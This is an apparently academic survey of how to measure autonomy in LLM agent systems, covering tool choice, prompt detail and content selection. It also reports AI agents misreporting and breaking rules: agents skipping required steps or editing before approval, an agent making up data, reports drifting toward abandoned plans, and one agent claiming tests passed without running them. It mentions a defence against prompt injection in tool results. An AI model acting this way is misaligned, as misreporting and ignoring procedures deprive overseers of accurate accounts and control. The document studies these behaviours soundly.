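A system's next tool call can change whenever a tester replaces a result, even if the model has no choice over that call. Suppose code searches the newspaper archive whenever the transport archive returns fewer than five documents. If the tester replaces a full list with an empty one, the next call changes every time, more reliably than it would if a model were choosing.

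Even a chain without branches can seem to respond to what a tool returns. *AgentArmor* (2025), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, distinguishes control dependency, in which an observation affects which tool the agent uses, from data dependency, in which it affects only the tool's parameters. If the tester changes a ridership figure, a scripted chain still calls the calculator next, but with a different number. It therefore makes sense to compare tool names and arguments separately, and to check whether code or the model filled in the arguments.

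The replaced-result test shows whether an agent's behavior depends on tool results. To find out whether the model is responsible for that dependence, the tester must also check the code and the prompt for rules. The test is more informative when the designer did not anticipate the replacement result, since code can only follow branches that someone has written.

### How AgentX moved choices from code to the agent

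The developers of AgentX-Model ran into this limit of written branches. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which designs and runs experiments to improve recommendation models. Within its Research Agent, an Assembler drafts an experiment proposal, and an Auditor reviews it in a separate context.

At first, engineers defined the sequence of reading, checking and repair, and language models carried out the steps. For new papers and baseline models, the engineers often had to code another branch to determine what to read or repair. They then moved these decisions into the agent's loop, so the agent now chooses which evidence to inspect and revises its proposal in response to the review.

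The harness still controls permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery. Automatic allocation still supplies the type of task, such as reproducing a published method or diagnosing a fault. The output checks cover what code can verify, such as whether a source reference exists, while the Auditor judges whether the experiment would answer its question. In one case, a draft passed the output checks but proposed to correct the wrong prediction. The Auditor found the mismatch by comparing the draft with the earlier experiment's report and code, and the Assembler rewrote the proposal.

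Both versions would probably pass the replaced-result test. If a tester changed a check's result, the old version could take a different coded branch and the new one could choose a different file to read. The difference should appear when a check returns a kind of result that no engineer had foreseen.

Yang and colleagues found that the change let the agent keep reading without committing to a proposal, carry too much material in its context, or reopen a broad investigation after a small review comment. They responded by scripting part of the order again, so the agent must first submit a complete proposal and then address whatever is blocking its approval. Limits on time, revisions and lack of progress end attempts that cannot win approval. The model therefore has wide freedom over what to read, but it shares control with the Auditor and the harness over when to stop.

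Their own definition of autonomy would not capture this change. They define autonomy as continuing research, within set goals and constraints, without a new human request for every experiment, and a coded sequence could also do that.

### A fixed alternation with a variable number of rounds

Code and an LLM also jointly control when the loop stops in the Creator–Inspector system described in *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*. The Creator writes a material model as a Python program, and code checks that the program runs, trains and makes predictions. The Inspector then judges whether the program meets each of nine physical constraints, such as the rule that a purely elastic process must not create energy. If the Inspector judges that any constraint is not met, the program goes back to the Creator.

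After the first approval, code requests two refinements, so a full run yields three approved models. The designers set the minimum amount of work, and the Inspector's verdicts can add to it. With Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles, the Inspector triggered about one additional model training per run without access to numerical tests and 0.08 with access. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, the figure rose from 0.2 without the tests to 1.6 with them.

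More rounds did not always mean better judgment. In a random sample of the models that the Opus Inspector rejected when it had no tests, 97% satisfied the constraints. The Inspector had real autonomy over the number of rounds, but it used many of them for unnecessary revisions.

The Inspector could choose tools only in the variant with numerical tests, where it was prompted to use them only when uncertain. With the same options, Opus usually ran one or two tools while Kimi ran either all of them or none, so Kimi's traces contain much less selection among tools.

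The developers made the Creator and Inspector alternate in a fixed order because Opus failed about one time in ten without an Inspector. Kimi failed 53% of the time without one. Adding an Inspector without tests reduced the failure rates to 5% for Opus and 40% for Kimi. The developers also supplied ready-made tests because an Inspector that wrote its own would introduce a new source of errors. They would relax the alternation and let a Creator call the Inspector on demand if Creators could reliably estimate when their own models were faulty.

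### Who chooses the available tools?

In both systems, the developers determined which tools the model could use. With a large library, narrowing down the tools becomes a decision of its own, and a model can take part in it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw*, compared three ways of giving an agent access to 104 tools for analysing satellite and other remote-sensing images:

- **Full list:** the prompt describes all 104 tools, which takes more than 20,000 tokens.
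- **Retrieved list:** before each question, software retrieves the 19 tools whose descriptions best match the question.
- **Exploration:** the agent, RS-Claw, sees only short summaries of groups of tools. It can open a group to read brief descriptions, then open one tool's full documentation.

In RS-Claw, the agent makes a tool callable by opening its documentation. If $V_k$ is the set of callable tools at step $k$ and the agent opens the document for tool $t_i$, then $V_{k+1} = V_k \cup \{t_i\}$. The set starts empty and grows through the agent's actions. When software retrieves the list of tools instead, the set stays the same throughout the run, so the agent cannot add a tool that the software missed.

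The table gives the percentage of 234 questions that each design answered correctly when the agent had to plan its own steps.

| Model | Full list | Retrieved list | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.7 | 59.2 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32b | 20.6 | 20.2 | 33.1 |

The full list lets the model call any of the 104 tools at any step, although Liu and colleagues call this design "passive". The retrieved list takes some of that choice away. RS-Claw lets the model choose which descriptions to read, but doesn't give it any more tools. It also cut the input by up to 86%, so its advantage over the full list may come largely from having less text to process.

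Designers can also restrict exploration through the prompt. The agents in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) can request a missing tool mid-task, but the prompt requires them to inspect the tools already on display first and then ask for one missing capability at a time. The model identifies what it lacks but follows the designer's rule for when it may ask.

### Long runs with few choices

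The number of tool calls is a poor measure of autonomy. If code ran the same calculator on all 5,000 documents in the bus-fare collection, the trace would show 5,000 calls and no choices by the model. A searcher that reads one report, then switches archives to check one article, makes only two or three calls, but it chooses where to search, what query to use and when to stop.

A long series of tool calls may involve few choices, even when a model writes every call. Yao and colleagues noticed that ReAct often failed by repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) treats three consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments as a sign of clumsy tool use, and its software then provides assistance. A repeated call still counts as the model's choice if the model had alternatives, but ten identical calls do not show ten times as much selection as one.

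The harness can also cause repetition. Zeng and colleagues ran the same model, Kimi K3, in several harnesses and found that three of them started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and retries. One of these also gave the model a timeout option that the harness itself rejected, so the model had to make the call again. In another harness, about 10% of the runs on a tool-use benchmark accounted for 73% of all turns, so a few very long runs can dominate the average turn count.

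A better measure is the share of decisions the model makes. For each call, a scorer can record whether the system had more than one option, whether the model's output determined which one the system took, and whether the call differed from the previous one. On this measure, the calculator run scores zero out of 5,000.

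## How much do the instructions leave to the model?

Designers can settle decision points in the prompt as well as in code. A model that follows a prompt listing every step has almost nothing left to choose, even though it still runs in an open loop. A high-level instruction states only the goal, so the model has to work out the steps.

### The bus-fare task in four prompts

Suppose the harness is the one from the open version of the bus-fare briefing, and only the prompt changes.

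| Prompt | What the agents receive | Decision points left open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Tell the council what a fare cut would probably do and how sure it can be." | 12 of 12 |
| Goal with facts | The goal, the size of the proposed cut and the location of the monthly ridership files | 12 of 12 |
| Goal with limits | The goal, a rule to search only the transport archive and a template of five headings | 10 of 12 |
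| Procedure | A numbered list: search the transport archive once for "bus fare reduction ridership", take the top 20 documents, copy the listed figures, send them to the analyst, run them through the given formula on the calculator, send the answer to the writer, report the listed figures under five headings, stop | 0 of 12 |

The added facts make the task easier but don't remove any choices, because the agents can still search wherever they like. The limits fix the source and the output's structure. The procedure fixes all twelve points, even though the code is the same as for the one-line goal.

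Instructions with numbered steps can still leave many choices to the model. "First, look for evidence on ridership" sets the first task, but the model chooses the query, the archive and the number of documents. A scorer therefore can't measure autonomy by counting steps or words, and has to check whether the prompt specifies each choice.

Some instructions shape the procedure without listing its steps. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent designed and tested image-recognition models for about ten weeks. The agent chose each of roughly 100 experiments, but its instructions required it to keep a change if it beat the best model so far and otherwise undo it. Under this rule, the agent could only build on its current best design, and it never went back to a discarded one, even when progress stalled. Safdar and Saadeldin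 attribute most of the agent's preference for small changes to the rule, though they had only one run and no agent under a different rule for comparison.

Suggestions had uneven effects. On its own initiative, the agent never tried several directions listed in the original brief, such as training a model to imitate a larger one. Safdar and Saadeldin later added a list of five example directions, and the agent's next set of experiments included versions of all five. A scorer who treated that list as optional would overestimate how many of the ideas were the agent's own.

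### When models do not follow the procedure

A written procedure removes choices only if the model follows it, and models often don't. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for the outcome, and found that in 48 of them the model broke at least one rule about procedure. Sometimes it did arithmetic in its own text instead of calling the required calculator. If the analyst in the bus-fare briefing did the same, it would be making a choice that the prompt was supposed to settle.

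Other studies also found agents departing from their instructions. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 of 32 reviews of coding agents reported problems with the prescribed workflow, including skipped or merged steps, edits before approval, and in one case a jump from step 2 to step 8. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. That share rose from 11% in the easiest settings to 45% in the hardest.

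Compliance also depends on the rule. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied developers' instruction files for coding agents and 6,541 code changes that agents made under them. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. Voria and colleagues judged compliance from the changed files, so they could not check steps that don't show up in those files. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found that an agent designed to help people reflect responded to rules about countable things, such as the length of its replies. It largely ignored an instruction to challenge its users gently, challenging them only 1.2% of the time.

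When a model skips a required step, its output determines what happens, even though the designer never gave it that choice. A scorer can therefore count the decisions the instructions leave open separately from the times the model departs from the instructions. Otherwise, an agent that is bad at following instructions would be scored as having a more autonomous design.

### Open procedure and missing information

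A short prompt may leave the procedure open, so that the model can choose among several acceptable ways to proceed. It may also omit information that the model needs and cannot work out, such as the size of the fare cut. A model that guesses the size is making a choice, but one that changes the question it is answering. Choosing which archive to search first, by contrast, changes only how it finds the answer.

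In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how missing information affects agents. They took tasks that agents could do with full instructions and deleted one or two important details about the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which file to use) or the context (such as which team "the team" means). In some runs, the agent also had a tool for asking a simulated user, who answered only questions about the deleted details. The table gives the percentage of tasks from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

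| Model | Full instructions | One detail deleted | One deleted, can ask | Two details deleted | Two deleted, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |

The scores with full instructions are perfect because Pu and colleagues selected tasks that these models could solve. Deleting details lowered the scores sharply, and letting the models ask for those details recovered much of the loss. An agent that gets a missing fact from a user still has to choose its own steps, so the missing facts probably caused most of the drop.

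Their method could also be used to classify a detail in a prompt by deleting it and running the task several times. Pu and colleagues call the deletion "outcome-critical" if the agent always fails and "benign" if it always succeeds, meaning that the model could infer the detail or manage without it. The test is imperfect because an agent may also fail when the prompt left it a real choice and it chose badly. Their categories of detail also don't cleanly separate facts from procedure, since "constraints" include methods and "inputs" include which tool to use.

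Describing a detail vaguely can do more harm than leaving it out. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail entirely could make the gap easier to notice.

Guidance on procedure can partly make up for vague instructions. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) gave agents recordings of a person doing a task. Grouping the recorded actions under subgoals raised the pass rate on vaguely described tasks from 76.7% to 90.7%, but had no effect on precisely described ones.

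### The wealth-management experiment

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) compared brief and detailed instructions for the same 12 tasks. The agent used GPT-4o and worked in a simulated office with file storage, a client database, a chat system and an issue tracker. Its tasks included adding up a client's assets, projecting the growth of a pension and arranging a meeting.

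The tasks had 49 checkpoints in total, such as opening the right files or saving the correct figure in the right folder. A task counted as solved only if the agent passed all of its checkpoints.

| Measure | Brief prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
| Average steps per task | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.137 | $0.124 |

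The agent therefore did better with less freedom, and at a slightly lower cost. But the detailed prompts also contained more information. In one task, the agent had to check whether the client database and a trust deed gave each beneficiary the same share. In the brief version, Milsom told the agent to "find discrepancies in trust beneficiaries" and produce a spreadsheet file, and named the sources and the columns. In the detailed version, he told it to "reconcile beneficiary percentages" in five steps: extract the trust's identifier, record the percentages given in the database, read those in the deed, match the names, and write a file for each trust. He also added a column for the difference, required an upload at the end, and told the agent to read the copies on its own disk before downloading anything.

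The detailed prompt leaves the model fewer choices because its five steps set the order of the work. Its sentence about local copies supplies a fact that the brief prompts omit, although the agent had the same copies on its disk in both conditions. With the brief prompts, the agent often tried to download files, ran into login pages or error messages, and sometimes made up data instead.

That fact probably explains most of the improvement. Four tasks account for the whole net gain of ten checkpoints. The agent's score rose from 25% to 75% on both trust beneficiaries and pension growth, from 50% to 100% on net worth, and from 20% to 100% on total assets. Milsom attributes these gains mainly to the agent finding the data. With the detailed prompts, the average score on the three tasks that depended on messages, calendars or the issue tracker stayed at about 35.5%. The prompts also did not improve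 the score on a tax calculation in which the agent had the data but made logical mistakes. If the agent's main problem had been choosing its own steps, the lists of steps should have helped on more tasks.

The detailed prompts did prevent some wasted effort. Sorting a client's expenses took 9 steps instead of 20 and cost about a third as much, with no change in the score.

With only 12 tasks and one model, even the overall difference is uncertain. If the other eight tasks stayed level and the prompts made no real difference, the four tasks that changed would all improve by chance about one time in 16.

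Milsom defines autonomy partly by how short the initial prompt is, but a short prompt may leave out the steps, the facts, or both. Separating the two effects would take four versions of each task, one with both facts and steps, one with only the facts, one with only the steps, and one with neither. In the bus-fare example, the useful comparison would be between a prompt that gives the goal and the facts and one that gives a procedure containing the same facts.

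### A short and a long prompt for coding agents

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs of 19 coding agents on 500 real software bugs. Two of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, ran in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. SWE-agent's prompt has about 350 characters, while the OpenHands prompt has 5,602 and, according to the paper, prescribes an eight-phase workflow.

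| Model | Bugs fixed with the short prompt | Bugs fixed with the long prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 70.4% | 3.8 points |

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the benefit of a detailed prompt depends on the model, and that a short one may be preferable for strong models. Claude 4 Sonnet used more scripts to reproduce the bug with the short prompt and did more searches with the long one. It did about the same amount of checking with the short and long prompts, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run respectively.

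However, both prompts give a procedure, not just a goal. The short one lists five steps: read the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit the source, rerun the script and consider edge cases. The long one has eight sections, one of which lists exploration, analysis, testing, implementation and verification. The order is similar in both, and both leave the model to choose which files to read and what to change. Some of the long prompt's extra length is general advice about efficiency, code quality and debugging.

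The harness changed along with the prompt. SWE-agent and OpenHands give the model different tools, which could explain some or all of the 19-point gain. The pattern fits the idea that stronger models need less guidance, but testing it would require running both prompts in the same harness.

Models that are free to adapt their approach to the task do not necessarily do so. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately on every bug, whether the fix was simple or complex. Claude 4 Sonnet, in OpenHands, consistently waited until about the tenth step to start editing.

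### The U-shaped effect in Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran

*Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied instruction detail more systematically, using 20 simulated household tasks. For the same task, an agent might receive a general instruction to clean the shoes or separate instructions to pick up the rag, soak it and wipe each shoe.

They compared four ways to measure how detailed an instruction is. Three are counts of words, of objects and of action verbs. The fourth, width, is the largest number of facts the agent has to keep track of at once to carry out the instruction. An instruction to clean $k$ shoes has a width of $k + 2$. With two shoes, the four facts are that the agent is holding the rag, the rag is wet, the first shoe is clean and the agent has reached the second.

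Huang and colleagues first trained models on a mixture of instructions. Width was the only measure consistently related to success. Agents succeeded less often as width increased, whether the task needed few instructions or many. The relationship between word count and success was much less stable, which is another reason not to judge a prompt by its length.

They then trained separate models on fine, medium and coarse instructions, and tested each on the kind it was trained on. Success was high with fine instructions, lowest with medium ones, and higher again with coarse ones.

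The recovery with coarse instructions probably does not mean that those models had learned to turn goals into steps. Huang and colleagues link it to models relying on what they see and paying little attention to the instruction. One coarse instruction covers many fine ones, so it is easier to predict from the scene. If $v$ is the scene, $c$ is a coarse instruction and $F(c)$ is the set of fine instructions it covers, then

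$$P(c \mid v) = \sum_{l \in F(c)} P(l \mid v).$$

A model gains little during training from learning to use instructions that it could predict from the scene. Removing all instructions lowered success by 36.3 percentage points for models trained on fine instructions, but only 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones. The coarse-trained models succeeded 15.6% of the time when given only the goal, compared with 12.8% when given no language.

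Models trained on fine instructions succeeded 34.9% of the time on the most detailed instructions but only 1.0% of the time on instructions of width 3, which existed for ten of the tasks. The success rate of models trained on coarse instructions fell less, from 26.3% to 22.9%.

The U shape may not apply to a chat model that receives one prompt at the start, because Huang and colleagues trained their models for this simulation and a program kept updating the instructions as the task progressed. But their results are a good reason for caution about any agent that does well with a short instruction. The agent may be running a routine it would have run anyway, rather than a procedure it worked out from the instruction.

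### Agents told to act freely or to check themselves

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) varied how much freedom the instructions nominally gave agents. They ran four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Two had "FULL autonomy" and were told to act on their own judgment. The other two had "LIMITED autonomy" and had to check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe before publishing it. In each pair, only one agent kept a memory between sessions.

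| Instructions | Memory | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Yes | 88.99 | 18.56 | 8 |
| Limited autonomy | Yes | 84.50 | 4.95 | 4 |
| Full autonomy | No | 66.24 | 5.05 | 5 |
| Limited autonomy | No | 93.15 | 5.33 | 11 |

The agent with full autonomy took part in twice as many communities as the one with limited autonomy when both had memory, but the agent with limited autonomy took part in more than twice as many when neither did. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it cannot become attached to particular communities.

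However, each combination had only one agent. The roughly 400 sessions per agent show in detail what each one did, but not how much two agents with identical instructions would differ. The reversal could come from an interaction between the instructions and memory, or from chance.

The four agents in this sample support one modest conclusion, that instructions to be cautious do not reliably keep an agent to a few communities. One agent with those instructions took part in 11. Estimating the average effect of either set of instructions would require several agents in each condition.

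The experiment also barely varied autonomy over procedure. Telling an agent that it has full autonomy does not let it choose what its other instructions have already fixed, and all four agents were told to follow the same seven-step routine in every session and "do ALL of these steps in order". They had to check notifications, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three, upvote what they found interesting, follow agents they had upvoted several times, post if they had something to contribute, and save a record of the visit.

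## Who decides what goes into the output?

Content selection means choosing which retrieved or computed material goes into the output. It covers the last two of the twelve decision points: which findings to include and how to structure them. A model can have full freedom over retrieval and none over content selection, or the reverse.

Both combinations are easy to build for the bus-fare briefing. In a free-search design, the searcher can use every archive and write its own queries, but the writer has to fill in five headings with a set list of figures. The searcher may run ten queries about the neighbouring city's reversed fare cut, but none of what it finds will reach the council. In a free-writing design, code fetches the same 20 documents every time, but the writer's only instruction is the one-sentence goal, and it chooses what to report from the documents.

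Content selection can also happen before the writer starts. If the searcher reads a document and doesn't pass it on, the writer can't use it, so a scorer has to check every handoff between agents.

### How designers fix the selection

Designers have several ways to take these choices away from the model, and most of them leave something open.

| Method | In the bus-fare briefing | What the writer still chooses |
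|---|---|---|
| Schema | A form with fields for ridership, revenue and date | Which value to enter when documents disagree |
| Required sections | Five headings | Which findings go under each heading |
| Cap on items | At most six findings | Which six |
| Ranking rule | Code scores the findings and passes on the top six | How to present them |
| Selection algorithm | A program picks the lead finding, using feedback on earlier briefings | How to word it |

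A prompt can also determine what the model includes. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes two prompts for writing a report from the same record of a task. One tells the model to include all known information, and the other tells it to include outstanding needs and leave out completed actions. Both require a rigid bulleted template. *Nomad* (2026) gives the model more choice over the number, order and mix of sections, but each section must be of an allowed type with a fixed schema.

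Ai2 Asta, a literature-review tool from the Allen Institute for AI, retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, then uses ranking algorithms to keep the 50 most relevant passages. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked it the same ten questions twice, four days apart. Depending on the question, 34.2% to 95.5% of the first report's references reappeared in the second. Some of this variation may come from retrieval, since the tool assigned four of the questions to a slightly different field of study the second time.

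In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ruled out retrieval as a cause by giving every system the same finished statistical results. They then measured how much the numbers in the reports overlapped from run to run.

| Method | What the model chooses | Overlap, brain imaging | Overlap, clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Findings, numbers and wording | 32.3% | 74.7% |
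| Output schema | The same, within a set structure | 22.0% | 90.0% |
| Template with slots | Which findings and numbers fill the slots | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Claims fixed before writing | Connecting prose | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The schema did not make the brain-imaging reports more consistent, probably because it fixed their format but not their findings. The clinical-trial reports were short and contained few numbers, so less could vary.

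In one brain-imaging analysis, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight participants, but only 8 still differed after adjusting for body mass index. Reporting only the first number would be very misleading, even though it is correct. Fan and colleagues prevent this by storing both numbers in a single claim before the model starts writing.

If the reported findings change between runs while the evidence stays the same, the designer has not fixed which findings are reported. It is harder to tell who decided when the findings stay the same, because a model can make the same choice in every run, as it can with tool calls.

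### The health-message field study

A selection algorithm can also make a single content decision and leave the writing to the model. One common type is the multi-armed bandit, which repeatedly picks an option, receives a reward and updates its estimate of that option's reward. It has to balance exploration (trying options it knows little about) against exploitation (picking the option that has done best so far). A contextual bandit also uses information about the situation, such as a user's answers to a questionnaire.

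Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, used a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling. This method draws a random value from each option's range of plausible rewards and picks the option with the highest draw, so options with uncertain rewards can still be picked.

The study lasted four weeks and had 54 active participants, mostly young adults at a university. Each day they answered short questions, wrote a reflection on their situation and received a message encouraging physical activity. Each message used one of four behaviour-change techniques: tracking one's own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise (gain-framing), stressing the harms of inactivity (loss-framing) or comparing oneself with others. The app picked one of five approaches at random each day, and participants rated how helpful the message was from 1 to 5.

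| Approach | Who chose the technique | Who wrote the message | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Psychologists, as a fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Bandit | Psychologists, as a fixed template | 2.76 |
| Bandit with model | Bandit | Model | 3.79 |
| Model | Model | Model | 3.79 |
| Model with history | Model, using earlier messages | Model | 3.89 |

Comparing "bandit with model" to "model" best isolates content selection. The model wrote the message in both conditions, using the same information about the user, but the bandit chose the technique in the first and the model chose it in the second. The average ratings were identical, and Hofer and colleagues still found no statistically significant difference after adjusting for factors such as mood and stress.

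Having the model write the message raised the rating by about one point. The templates differed in more than wording, because they ignored the participant's reflection. In interviews, some participants said they were frustrated to write a whole paragraph and get a generic reply.

When the model chose the technique, it picked gain-framing 60–70% of the time, whereas the bandit spread its choices more evenly. As with the trained router in Adaptive-RAG, the component outside the language model made the more varied choices. The model's preference may partly reflect the designers' prompt, which linked positive scores on one of the questionnaire's scales to gain-framing and negative scores to loss-framing.

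Even in the "model" condition, the model had limited freedom because it chose from a list of four techniques and followed an eight-step prompt. The study therefore shows what happened when one content decision moved from an algorithm to a model. It measured how helpful the messages seemed, not whether people exercised more.

### What research agents settle when they write

A research agent with a broad question has many more decisions to make about content. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents make these decisions when the user gives a task and some background and then answers no further questions.

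The researchers wrote pairs of requests that differed in one fact about the user. In one pair, a student asked for a two-week backpacking itinerary in Southeast Asia, and only the student's gender differed. The main study had 272 runs on 24 tasks, with models from five families.

An evaluator model then read the search requests and final reports without knowing which user the agent had. It judged whether each one fitted the first version of the user ($s = 1$), the second ($s = -1$), or both or neither ($s = 0$). The contrast for a pair is

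$$d = \frac{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}}{2},$$

so it equals 1 when each run clearly fits its own user and 0 when the two runs get the same score. The average contrast was 0.15 for search requests and 0.83 for final reports.

The agents mostly chose the same research scope for both versions of the user. In a smaller exploratory analysis, they worked on the same broad sub-question for both versions in 363 of 390 comparisons. Within those sub-questions, they divided their searches differently. In 41 of 57 cases, the division differed more between versions of the user than between repeated runs for the same version.

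The final recommendations differed far more. When two facts about the user were relevant, none of the 266 search requests reflected both, but 25 of the 29 final reports that the evaluator could classify did. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because a query is a few words long and a report can run to pages. The agents also made their last retrieval before writing their first draft in 84 of the 86 runs with a saved draft.

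A scorer who looked only at the searches would therefore miss most of the adaptation to the user. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because a search for cheap hostels may serve a particular user without revealing anything about them, and the evaluator could classify both reports in only 62.7% of pairs. In the surviving records of human checks, two reviewers agreed on 61.5% of just 13 items.

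An agent may also have to choose the criteria for a judgment. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, with instructions to pay special attention to growth, to resilience or to neither. Neither agent asked what the priority meant. Six reports with growth as the priority ranked the companies on it. In four of them, an agent built on an OpenAI model took risk or predictability into account and put Microsoft first. In the other two, an agent built on an Anthropic model looked at the pace of growth and put Alphabet first.

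The OpenAI-based agent used much the same material under all three instructions. Nine documents that it used under every instruction accounted for 94% of its citations, and its search wording did not differ detectably, though with only six runs per instruction, the tests could have missed small differences. Yet 11 of its 12 reports with a stated priority focused on that priority, so the agent seems to have adapted mostly in how it wrote the reports.

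The council's request leaves the same kind of choice open. A writer could judge the fare cut by ridership, lost revenue or its effect on poorer residents, and reach a different conclusion each time from the same 20 documents.

### Finding what a system left out

A trace records each search as a tool call, but when a writer leaves out a finding, there is no call to record. The omission also leaves no text to check, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Many checking tools work from the output back to the source. For example, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits a clinical summary into statements and checks each one against the patient's records. This can catch a false statement but not a finding that the summary leaves out.

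Omissions can be a bigger problem than unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements.

To measure content selection, a scorer can compare the retrieved material with the final text:

1. List the distinct findings in the retrieved material.
2. Mark the ones that appear in the output.
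3. For each missing finding, check whether a template, a cap, the prompt or another agent kept it out.
4. Count the rest as the writer's omissions, provided the findings were in its context when it wrote.

Suppose the searcher finds 40 distinct facts about bus fares and the briefing contains 12. If the template has fields for only 20 of the 40, the writer chose 12 of those 20, and the designer excluded the other 20. If the prompt lists the 12 facts to report, the writer chose none of them.

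Software can do some of the work of finding what a summary omits. In OmitEHR, a model trained on summaries that clinicians wrote ranks the sentences in a patient's record by how likely a clinician would be to include them. An LLM then checks whether the new summary covers each of the top 100. Clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 per admission as real.

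Scoring autonomy requires only the coverage check, because leaving out a trivial detail is as much a choice as leaving out a vital one. The ranking is still useful when the retrieved material contains thousands of sentences.

COVERAGE-TRACE tests whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source but not in the summary. A language model calculates how probable the summary is given the original source and given the altered one. If the probability barely changes, the summary probably omits the fact. In tests on 80 pairs of summaries, the method gave the summary without the fact a higher omission score than the one with it about 76–83% of the time, depending on the model. That fell to 59–62% after Karkehabadi and colleagues adjusted for the effect of harmless rewording, so the method responds partly to wording, not just meaning.

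Neither tool can find evidence the search missed. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) examines the search itself by estimating whether the documents an agent read support the same conclusion as the wider pool of candidate documents.

### Comparing plans, logs and reports

Asking the agent what it did and what it left out would be easier, but the agent also chooses what to include in its answer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records from a collection of 5,851 coding sessions: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls and its final message to the developer.

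On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. Most of that omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. But a reader who has only the message learns little about the process. When a model reconstructed the types of action from the message alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

Sparse reports were not a clear sign of bad work. The share of actions left out of the reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

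Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the actions. They turned the report $R$, the plan $P$ and the log $L$ into sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. The "repair" index is

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both records in the same order, and $|R|$ is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run a test, but actually reads, writes and reads again. If it reports the planned steps, the report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the index is $(3-2)/3$, or about 0.33.

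The median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back toward that plan.

The formula itself produces some of that rise. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence shared by the report and the plan must also appear in the log. Repeating the calculation with reports swapped at random between sessions would show how much of the correlation comes from the formula.

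One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only text searches through the test files, with no test run. It is unclear how often this happens, because the model that checked claims against the logs agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample.

Likewise, if the writer of the bus-fare briefing adds a note saying it considered all the evidence from other cities, a scorer should check the log to see which documents from those cities it received.

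## How are multi-agent designs sorted into low and high autonomy?

People often assume that a system with more agents has more autonomy. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) build this assumption into their definitions in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*. They use "AI agent" for a single program with high autonomy within a specific task, such as a smart thermostat. They use "agentic AI" for several agents working together, to which they assign a broader level of autonomy. Their example is a smart home in which separate agents handle the weather forecast, energy prices, security and backup power.

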